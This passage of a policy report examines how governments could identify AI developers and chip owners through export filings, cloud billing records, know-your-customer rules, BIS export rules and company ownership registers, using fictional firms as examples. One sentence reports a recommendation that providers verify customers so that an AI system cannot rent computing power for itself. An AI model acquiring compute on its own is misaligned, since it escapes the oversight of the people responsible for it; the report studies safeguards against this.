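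Even so, this is a large improvement on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) older reports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on controlling arms and sensitive technology. According to BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, exporters file those reports only twice a year, and the reports don't cover reexports, so a Singapore reseller's sale to Malaysia would not appear in them.

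### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia receives none of these reports automatically, so it is trying to build its own records. Johari, the trade minister, said on 12 November that the planned disclosure requirement for data centres would be set in law. He later limited the requirement to chips under US export controls, in written answers that appear in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

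The narrower declaration requirement suits export enforcement. It would still cover Nvidia's advanced chips made in Taiwan, because American export controls apply to them even in servers built abroad. Malaysian declarations would also be easier to compare with American sales reports, since both would count roughly the same products. The narrower requirement is a poor choice for electricity planning, because chips outside the controls also draw power. It also gives the US government some say over what Malaysian companies must declare, because the list changes whenever BIS changes its rules.

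The Digital Ministry expects to present a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have only until about mid-February to obtain an American licence under the separate rule on remote access. Johari's ministry is already gathering information about customers but doesn't yet have details of the Chinese ones.

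Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds the gap understandable because Malaysia had never required operators to disclose this information and most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He also points to colocation, in which a data centre provides the building, power and cooling, and customers bring their own servers. The operator of such a site may not have imported any chips and may know little about who uses them. A disclosure law that covered operators but not their tenants could therefore miss the importers.

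The buyer list Johari requested would avoid some of these problems. The Straits Times reported that Malaysian officials want the names of Nvidia's data centre customers to add them to a public registry and monitor whether the equipment later leaves the country. Customs could then search by company name, which is much easier than searching by tariff code, but the list would be out of date after the first resale. Tan's priority is a secure, confidential reporting system, and it is not obvious how that would fit with a public registry.

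### Who may share customs data?

American officials can't freely share export filings with Malaysia. Census Bureau regulations restrict the filings to official purposes and generally forbid federal employees from disclosing them outside the federal government, except to parties to the shipment. Exporters also may not hand over the official filing for "nonofficial purposes", which include any use by a foreign government or a state agency. New York's AI office therefore can't rely on export filings to find developers that haven't registered.

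The Secretary of Commerce can release filings if keeping them confidential would be contrary to the national interest. Another law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, protects licence applications and the reports that BIS requires, also with a national interest exception. That law restricts public disclosure, so BIS may be freer to share section 743.10 reports with Malaysia in confidence. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison, so they have a strong reason to refuse to share information when they are unsure.

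Under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which binds both countries, one government can ask another for information from an export declaration to check an import declaration. The request must concern an identified case, and the country asking must have reasonable grounds to doubt the declaration, must have made its own checks first, and must keep the answer confidential. This procedure is badly suited to Johari's request, because he needs the names to find the cases. It would work well if Malaysian customs already suspected that QML Compute had declared too few servers.

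Governments can exchange customs data in bulk under agreed safeguards, as the United States and Canada have done with import records since 1990. Each country uses the other's import records to compile most of its statistics on exports there. The exchange began as a way to improve statistics and save exporters paperwork, so it isn't a model for enforcement.

Malaysia could also ask the sellers for sales records. American confidentiality rules protect the official filing, but Larkfell can disclose its own invoices if its contracts allow it. Nvidia could likewise list its direct customers, though it may not know every later buyer.

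The United States has reasons to help. When BIS decides on licences for the five countries, it considers how well each country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Those threats would be more reasonable if Malaysia had the information it needs to comply.

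### Commercial trade databases

People without access to government files can buy shipment records from companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius. These companies collect records that some governments release or sell, standardize the names in them and make the records searchable. For goods that reach the United States by sea, the records usually include the shipper, the recipient, the weight and a description of the cargo.

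In October 2024, Bloomberg used trade records to report that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had sent 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August that year. The servers were a model designed for AI chips, which a tariff code alone would not have shown, and few people would have thought to look for AI hardware at a drug company. The model can hold either Nvidia or AMD chips, so the number of servers was not enough to establish how many chips of each type Russia had received.

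Coverage is uneven, especially for AI servers, which often travel by air. The US law that makes ship manifests public doesn't cover aircraft manifests, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2020 in a case Panjiva brought. Companies can also ask the government to keep their names out of public shipping records. An analyst could therefore conclude almost nothing from not finding QML Compute in a trade database. If the company did appear, the analyst would have a good lead, though the entry would contain the same misspellings and warehouse addresses as the official papers.

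### Public estimates of who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the number of chips sold from the revenue that Nvidia and other chip designers report. It divides that revenue among products using company statements and outside estimates, then divides by estimated prices. To work out who owns the chips, it uses companies' announcements and equipment spending, and reports from analysts and journalists. It converts different chips into "H100 equivalents" so they can be added together, and gives ranges along with its central estimates.

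Estimates of chip purchases based on a company's spending have to be given as wide ranges. A company that announces it has spent $10 billion on AI data centres would have bought about 133,000 chips if 60% of the money went on servers at $45,000 per chip, or about 267,000 if 80% went on servers at $30,000 per chip. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and the results differ by a factor of two even without considering which model of chip the company bought.

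The worldwide total is probably more reliable than any one owner's share, because it is based on audited revenue. Estimates for individual owners are most reliable for the largest listed technology companies, which publish their accounts and often announce big purchases. Private companies and smaller cloud providers disclose less. Epoch AI has compiled a list of individual AI supercomputers from public sources. In 2025 the list contained about 500 systems, which Epoch AI estimated to be 10–20% of the world's total capacity.

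A government can use these estimates to learn roughly how much compute the biggest companies own, but not to find QML Compute, whose 2,000 chips are too few to show up in the rounded totals. The estimates also assign chips to their owners, so a chip counted as Microsoft's may have been used entirely to train models for OpenAI.

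## What can cloud providers tell a government about their customers?

To bill their customers, cloud providers have to know who rents their chips, how many they rent and for how long. Their records are therefore the best source on who uses chips that somebody else owns. In the Quillmere example, the only record of where the group trained its newest model is the cloud account of Northlight Research, the subsidiary that rented 20,000 H100 chips from an American provider for five months.

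### What the records contain

| Record | What the provider can learn about Northlight | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Contract name, contact people, sign-in addresses | Who owns Northlight, unless the provider asked |
| Payments | Paying bank account, billing address, amounts | Whose money it is |
| Allocation logs | Which machines Northlight had, and when | What ran on them |
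| Bills | Hours of chip use, storage, data transferred | How much calculation the chips did |
| Technical measurements | Power draw, network traffic, how busy the chips were | The model, its training data and its purpose |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can use such records to work out how much compute a customer's job used and whether it trained a model or ran a finished one. The two tend to look different from outside, because thousands of chips training one model run almost constantly for weeks and exchange data all the time, while chips that answer queries work in smaller groups and get busier when users are awake. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a model generating attempts at a task looks much like a model answering queries. A customer could also disguise a training run, which the paper counts among the unsolved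 problems.

Northlight's provider could probably tell that someone was training a very large model, but not what the model was for. Heim and colleagues write that without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't check what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. The provider might have clues to who was behind the account. If Quillmere's engineers sign in with Quillmere email addresses, for instance, the provider could find the connection in its logs, but it has no reason to look as long as the bills are paid.

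The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars American providers that serve the public from giving customer records to the government unless the customer consents, there is an emergency, or the agency has a subpoena or other legal authority. So a government that wants regular reports needs a rule that requires them.

### Resellers, colocation and in-house chips

If Northlight rented its chips through a reseller, the provider might never learn its name. Suppose Ostrey Cloud, a fictional reseller, rents 60,000 chips and sublets them to 30 customers, including Northlight. The provider would have a single account with enough compute to train three models like Quillmere's, although Ostrey has never trained one. A government relying on that account would investigate Ostrey and know nothing of Northlight. The provider could require Ostrey to identify its customers, but Ostrey has a good commercial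 reason to refuse, since the provider could then try to sell to those customers directly.

The operator of a colocation site, where tenants bring their own servers, knows even less. It knows its tenants' names and how much space and power they use. Northlight's 20,000 chips would need almost 30 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling, so an operator would notice a tenant of that size. But the tenant would be the cloud provider that owns the machines, and the operator would have no record of Northlight.

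Companies such as Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where there may be no customer account or bill. Heim and colleagues want rules for providers to cover this internal use too, so that an AI company can't avoid them by saying it isn't a customer. They leave out services that offer access to a ready-made model, which seems right for finding developers, because the businesses that send queries to Quillmere's model as its customers haven't trained anything.

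### Calculating compute from a bill

Providers commonly charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. To convert chip-hours into operations, an analyst can use the formula

compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100 peaks at about 990 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days contain about 7.78 × 10^6 seconds. For 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

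990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 1,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 3% of the 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer in New York and California.

The provider knows exactly how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can look up their peak speed, but utilisation is much harder to establish. The usual monitoring figure is the share of time a chip was busy with any task, which can be close to 100% while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it is capable of. The number format also affects the total. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chip-hours could yield twice as many operations. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same in both cases because it is calculated by multiplying speed by bit length.

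Even without knowing utilisation, a provider can calculate the most computation a customer could do. Northlight's contract covers 72 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^26 operations at full 16-bit speed. The provider could have worked out on the day it signed the contract that Northlight might pass 10^26 operations, though at 40% utilisation this wouldn't happen until day 146. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be $144 million, which is large enough for the provider to notice without an algorithm.

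The November 2026 export threshold of 12 million TPP is far lower. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or four racks of its B300s are enough to exceed it.

| H100 chips | Days at 40% utilisation | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 (just above the export threshold) | 90 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3% |
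| 20,000 (Northlight) | 150 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 103% |
| 32,500 | 90 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% |

At this rate, 758 H100s would take ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, though they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just over a year. A list of customers above 12 million TPP would therefore include many companies far from training a frontier model.

### Customers who use several providers

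These totals are correct only if the customer uses a single provider. Suppose Northlight had rented 7,000 chips from each of two providers and 6,000 from a third. Each provider would have no record of the other two, so it would calculate between 3.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations and correctly conclude that the total for its own chips was well under 10^26.

Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But the state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and a developer can do these at different providers by moving the model between them. It may do so for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google.

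A government could detect developers who split their computing between providers by collecting reports from every provider at a lower threshold and adding them up. If providers had to report every customer above 10^25 operations, a developer would need at least ten providers to do 10^26 operations without appearing in any report. The lower threshold would also lead to reports on many more customers who are of no interest. The totals would be right only if officials recognised when accounts in different names belonged to the same group.

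### The case for know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their clients are before they move money for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. Their plan for the US government has four parts:

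1. Set a threshold in total operations that catches developers of frontier models and few others. Providers could calculate it from the chip-hours they already bill, and the government would revise it regularly as training became more efficient.
2. Tell providers what information to collect, what records to keep and how to look for fraud. They would report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles set by the government.
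3. Build up a team in the Commerce Department that could design the scheme with the industry, run it and enforce it.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

They also suggested changing the export regulations to bar providers from supplying compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. In a footnote that looks more relevant now than it did in 2023, they recommended checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system can't rent computing power for itself.

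Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. They argued that the US can't control a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a renter is using and cut it off at any time. A ban could also push Chinese companies towards their own technology and lose American providers business.

Heim and colleagues went further in 2024 and proposed four roles for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and in some cases denying service to customers who break the rules. They compare this to aviation, where airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. They also wanted the checks to cover domestic customers. This is important for finding developers, because checks on foreign customers alone would have missed Northlight, an American company.

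Record keeping seems much easier to justify than enforcement. When a provider records a doubtful estimate of utilisation, an official can ask the customer about it later. But a provider that cuts off a customer based on that estimate could stop a lawful training run worth over $100 million because it assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 35%.

#### Privacy, cost and moving elsewhere

Egan and Heim say that limiting compute doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already know how much each customer uses. Providers do know how many chip-hours customers use, but many would have to start asking who owns their customers. The argument also leaves open what happens to the information once the government has it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of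 US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks for customers of American clouds.

Sharing information would help providers find customers who split their work among them, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on how to do this without breaking antitrust law. But several of the largest providers also develop their own models, and Northlight would not want them to tell each other how much compute it is buying. Reporting to a government office instead would avoid that, provided the office kept the reports confidential.

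The cost of identity checks depends mainly on how many customers they cover. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a check is a trivial expense at that scale. Checking everyone who rents a small server for a website would be a much larger expense.

Customers might still move to providers in countries with fewer checks. ITIF thought the 2024 American proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive, and Heim and colleagues accept that oversight by providers will work only if many countries adopt it. The United States has since partly addressed this problem through its control over chips. A customer who leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one will usually find the same Nvidia chips there, subject to the same American export rules.

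### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

The US government came close to adopting part of this plan. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, and the Commerce Department asked for public comments that September, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). The proposed rule itself didn't appear until January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have made American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. By then it also carried out part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains. ("IaaS" is infrastructure as a service, the industry's name for renting out computing power.)

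Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers and recording details such as their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The duties would have extended to foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so an American provider couldn't have stopped at identifying the reseller.

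The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a provider ignored "market realities on customer information access". This is a fair point about resale, where the company required to check identities may not be the one that deals with the customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity practices would do more to prevent abuse than identity checks. It may be right about hackers, who can use stolen identities, but those practices wouldn't help a government find out who was training large models.

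The proposal combined two different problems, hacking and AI. Hackers may need only a few cheap servers, so the identity checks had no minimum size and would have applied to a huge number of small accounts. Only the reports on large models were about AI, and a rule limited to those reports would have affected very few customers.

The proposal seems to have lapsed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the document from March 2025, lists it as not finalised, and BIS doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order removed the basis for the reports on large models. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could presumably still revive them.

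### KYC as a condition of selling chips

Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used its control over chip exports to require customer checks. Its January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, which BIS would otherwise presume to refuse. The applicant must get a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and submit it to BIS. It must also list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent companies have their headquarters there.

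A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises it. It must also keep military users and other prohibited parties from using those models remotely.

This is more detail about cloud customers than any other American rule requires in advance, but the list covers only intended users, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. The rule may also produce few lists. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has told investors it has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

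### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a much broader rule on 19 November 2026. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a covered company. A company is covered if it or an ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau, China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as also covering any company that people in those countries own or control. The difference could matter for a Singapore company whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai.

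BIS counts data centres as one if they share chips and workloads over a network, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of three unrelated data centres, or 33 million TPP in all, without any of the three passing the threshold. Each operator would know only about its own 700, like the providers that Northlight might have divided its work among.

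The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight explain that it can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. To comply, a data centre would need to know who its customers' customers are and what they receive, but cloud records lack this information.

BIS deals with this mainly by requiring chip sellers to obtain information about a data centre's KYC checks, including whether people from the restricted countries own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Data centres that want chips therefore have a strong incentive to find out who their customers are, even in countries with no KYC law.

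The duty continues after delivery. Suppose QML Compute, Quillmere's Malaysian subsidiary, stops using some of its 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to Chinese companies. Those 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so QML Compute would need a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale point out that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies. Jones Day write that suppliers must notify recipients of this restriction when the original sale doesn't need a licence, so the supplier should have warned QML Compute.

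BIS's older restriction, on chips "for" Chinese companies, instead depends on primary use, which BIS treats as more than 50% of the chips. QML Compute would not meet this test, because its Chinese customers would have only 40% of its chips. A Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre would meet it, even though the company's total of about 9.5 million TPP would be below the threshold in section 744.24. An operator therefore needs to know both how much computing power a customer rents and what share of the data centre's chips the customer uses.

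Data centres that were already providing this much compute to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. The licence requirement doesn't apply if a data centre provides the compute only for a commercial recommendation system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

Section 744.24 has two large gaps for a government that wants a list of cloud customers. First, the KYC records stay with data centres and chip sellers until BIS asks for them, so BIS regularly receives licence applications but no register of who rents what. Second, the National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. The failed 2024 proposal would have required identifying the foreign customers of those data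 centres. No federal rule seems to require regular reports on a domestic customer like Northlight.

### Can BIS regulate remote access?

BIS's legal authority for all this is uncertain. For years, it advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit anything to the user. Cloud companies have based their compliance on that understanding for nearly two decades, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

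BIS can reply that section 744.24 controls chips. The law lets it restrict exports according to how the buyer will use the goods, and a seller is still shipping chips to a data centre even if it knows that a Chinese company will rent them. The argument is weaker for a data centre that imported its chips years ago and now signs up a new customer. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, which its regulations also control. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS hasn't clearly identified which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

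BIS also maintains that the older restriction always covered remote use, and it tells violators to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a rule that nobody had noticed. Companies that report themselves will give BIS records of earlier customers that it could not easily get otherwise, but a company that relied on the old advice may well prefer to wait for a court to decide. That could take a long time, since export controls are largely exempt from the usual procedures for challenging federal rules.

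Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but it had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, so opponents of the new rule can reasonably ask why the agency wanted the power if it already had it. However, agencies do sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power in order to avoid lawsuits.

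The bill will expire if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may overtake it. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach that act to the annual defence bill, including provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres abroad.

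## How can the company behind a purchase be identified?

The rules on selling chips and renting them out both depend on who owns the customer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that advanced chips need a licence anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's follow-up *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that servers containing the chips also need a licence.

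The requirement dates from November 2023. Exporters came to doubt whether it still applied because BIS moved it into a much broader rule in January 2025 and then announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce that rule's new requirements. The guidance says the older requirement applied throughout.

The law's restrictions depend on the buyer's ultimate parent because new companies are easy to set up. A Chinese company that can't buy chips in its own name can register a Singapore subsidiary within days, so a rule based only on the registered buyer would be very easy to avoid. Replacing the parent is harder, though a group can still sell the subsidiary or spin it off.

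It isn't always clear where a parent company has its headquarters, for example when a holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has directors in Shanghai and staff in Singapore. BIS gave no guidance on how to decide this when it corrected its chip rules in April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, and the May 2026 guidance gives none either.

The test also applies only to companies, so a Singapore company that a Chinese citizen personally owns has no parent. Crowell & Moring (2026) still advise chip sellers to trace a company's beneficial owners, which seems sensible because tracing them may reveal a parent that the company's paperwork leaves out. The customer checks under the November 2026 rule on remote access also cover control, because BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs, as the National Law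 Review explains.

### Tracing an ownership chain

To find out who owns QML Compute, Quillmere's Malaysian subsidiary, an investigator would first use its company number to look up its entry in the Malaysian register. The entry lists the shareholders and how many shares each holds. If a shareholder is another company, the investigator looks it up in its home register, and continues until the chain reaches individuals, a government or a listed company with scattered shareholders. The investigator needs the owners on the date of the sale, who may not be the owners today.

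QML Compute's ownership chain has one step, to Quillmere Holdings in the United States. But the investigator has to show that no other company owns Quillmere Holdings to establish that it is the *ultimate* parent. If it is registered in Delaware, as many American companies are, the state has no list of its shareholders. If it were listed, its annual report would name its main subsidiaries, and anyone with more than 5% of its shares would have to disclose the stake. Because it is private, the investigator has to ask Quillmere who owns it.

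Ownership shared among several companies causes a different problem, because similar-sounding tests can give different answers. In a fictional example, a Singapore company called Tessaline Cloud wants to buy chips. Two of the companies behind it, Orlane and Varrick, are Chinese and on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations.

```
Orlane Group             Varrick Electronics      Casimir Fund
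(China, listed)          (China, listed)          (Singapore)
      | 60%                     |                      |
Pellworth Holdings              |                      |
(Singapore)                     |                      |
      | 30%                     | 20%                  | 50%
      +-------------------------+----------------------+
                                |
                         Tessaline Cloud
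                           (Singapore)
```

A shareholders' agreement also lets Orlane choose three of Tessaline's five directors.

| Test | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone own a majority? | The largest stake is Casimir's 50% | No |
| What share of the profits would reach the listed companies? | 60% × 30% + 20% | 38% |
| Do listed companies own half, under BIS's 50% rule? | 30% + 20% | Yes, exactly 50% |
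| Who controls the board? | Orlane chooses three of five directors | Orlane |

The 50% rule gives a higher figure than the profit calculation because it doesn't multiply percentages down the chain. Orlane owns more than half of Pellworth, so the rule treats Pellworth as if it were listed itself and counts its whole 30% stake in Tessaline. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) explains that BIS took this method from the Treasury's sanctions rules.

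Under this method, a small change in ownership can greatly change the total. If Orlane sold 11% of Pellworth and kept 49%, Pellworth's stake would no longer count, and the listed companies' total would drop from 50% to Varrick's 20%. Yet their share of Tessaline's profits would fall only from 38% to about 35%, and Orlane would still choose most of the board.

Whether Tessaline has an ultimate parent depends on how "parent" is defined. If a parent is whoever controls the board, Tessaline's parent is Orlane, and the chips need a licence. If a parent must own a majority of the shares, it has no parent. New York's definition of an affiliate avoids this difficulty because it depends on control, but an outsider usually can't see a shareholders' agreement that gives someone control.

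### BIS's 50% rule is still suspended

Before September 2025, Entity List restrictions did not apply to a legally distinct subsidiary unless BIS added it by name. Listed companies could register new subsidiaries faster than BIS could list them. The 50% rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least half. In the example BIS gives in the Federal Register (2025), one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, so the restrictions would cover the firm and any foreign company in which it owns half.

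Exporters would have to work out the ownership percentages themselves and would be liable even for good-faith mistakes. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but couldn't establish the size of its stake would have to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption. Smaller stakes and shared directors wouldn't trigger the restrictions, but BIS would treat them as warning signs.

The rule isn't in force. BIS suspended it in November 2025 under a trade truce with China, initially until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). On that day BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the extended truce also ends, according to the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule hasn't changed and will return in January unless BIS acts again. Another extension seems quite possible, since the US now uses the rule to bargain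 with China.

The suspension doesn't affect the ultimate-parent test for chips. A general prohibition also bars sellers from knowingly dealing with a front for a listed company, whoever owns the front. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* describes this prohibition as a catchall. The prohibition helps only when the seller has some reason to know that the buyer is a front.

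BIS argued that the 50% rule would be fairly easy to follow because exporters already do similar checks for the Treasury. USCBC (2025), an association of American companies that do business in China, replied that the Treasury's system doesn't carry over well, because the Treasury has a single consolidated list and gathers its own intelligence on ownership. This is a good objection. BIS accepts that its own public list would no longer include every restricted company, and that checks on privately held companies would take longer. It estimated that applying the rule to the Entity List would produce only about 170 more licence applications a year, but that is a poor measure of the work involved, because exporters have to check a customer's ownership even when no licence turns out to be needed.

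BIS also added nobody to the list itself between October 2025 and late November 2026. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that a list that isn't updated covers fewer and fewer of the companies that matter, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. The 50% rule would have covered listed companies' new subsidiaries during that time, but not intermediaries that those companies don't own.

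### What company registers collect

Applying these tests requires knowing who holds what percentage of a company. Ordinary company registers often list only direct shareholders, or none. Many governments have therefore created beneficial-ownership registers, in which companies name the people who ultimately own or control them, usually anyone with more than about 25%.

| Place | What companies file | What officials check | Who can see the owners |
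|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State registers: name and an agent for legal papers, often no owners. Federal register: beneficial owners, but only for foreign companies registered in a state | Little | Authorised officials and some banks |
| United Kingdom | Directors, shareholders, people with significant control | Identity of directors and controllers | Anyone, free of charge |
| European Union | Beneficial owners, in national registers | Varies by country; new rules require more | Officials, banks, and people with a legitimate interest |
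| Singapore | Directors and shareholders; controllers in a separate register | Companies must confirm details yearly | Anyone can buy the shareholder list; only officials see the controllers |

The United States had begun to build a much larger register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small and medium-sized companies had to tell the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million companies, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of the total. The foreign companies still covered don't have to report American owners.

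For tracking AI developers, the lack of company ownership records may be the most damaging gap in any of the four systems. Suppose Northlight Research LLC, which rented the chips for Quillmere's newest model, is a Delaware company. Delaware records the company's name and its agent's name, but FinCEN no longer requires it to report its owners. The original law might not have covered Northlight anyway, because it exempted many large companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. But it would have covered a small company set up to rent chips for an undisclosed owner.

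Britain's company register, Companies House, has published the "people with significant control" of companies since 2016, and anyone can download the whole dataset. It had little power to question what companies filed until March 2024, when it gained the power to query and reject filings. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and controllers to prove their identity. Existing ones had to do the same over roughly the next year, and Companies House expected six to seven million people to go through the process.

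Identity checks stop people from inventing a director or using a stranger's name, but they don't show that the person owns what the company says they own. A real person who holds shares for somebody else can pass the check easily.

In 2018 the EU required its members to open their registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in November 2022 as too great an interference with privacy, and several countries closed their registers within days. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering, and it presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have one. Member states had until July 2026 to apply it. A chip supplier might qualify if it wanted to keep laundered money out of a sale, but export compliance alone doesn't seem to count as a legitimate interest.

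Singapore's registry rules matter most for chips. Anyone can buy a company's profile, which lists its directors and direct shareholders, for a few dollars. Since 2020, companies have also had to file the names of their controllers, but only public agencies can look them up. New rules in June 2025 made companies confirm those details every year and tell the registrar which directors and shareholders are nominees, meaning that they act on someone else's instructions. The public can now find out that a person is a nominee, but not who gives the instructions. American exporters have to know who that is, but they have only the same access as the public.

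Registers with a 25% ownership threshold can omit stakes that count toward BIS's 50% rule. Varrick's 20% and Pellworth's 30% of Tessaline together reach 50%, but such a register would omit Varrick's stake. An exporter who relied on it would count only Pellworth's 30% and wrongly conclude that the rule didn't apply.

### How often the entries are missing or wrong

The best measurements come from Britain, because researchers can download its data. Global Witness, a campaign group, analysed the register in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found that about 335,000 companies, roughly one in twelve, stated that they had no person with significant control. Some of these statements were surely true, because a company with five equal shareholders may have nobody who holds more than 25%. The register also listed some 4,000 controllers under the age of two, including one who had not yet been born.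 Most of these were probably typing errors, but they show that nobody had checked the dates.

The results were worse for foreign companies that own British property, which have had to register their beneficial owners since 2022. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found that essential information about the owners was missing or not public for about 109,000 of 152,000 properties, or 71%. Many of the companies had followed the law. Often the company was held through a trust whose details weren't public.

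For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked firms that set up companies to create untraceable ones. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, so the figures may well be lower today.

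These error rates are averages over companies that mostly have nothing to hide, and none of the studies looked at chip buyers. A company that wants to conceal its owner will choose a jurisdiction and a structure that let it legally leave the ownership entry blank or fill it in correctly without revealing the owner. Error rates are therefore probably higher among the companies that interest export officials, and better data entry wouldn't reduce them much.

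### Who owns Megaspeed?

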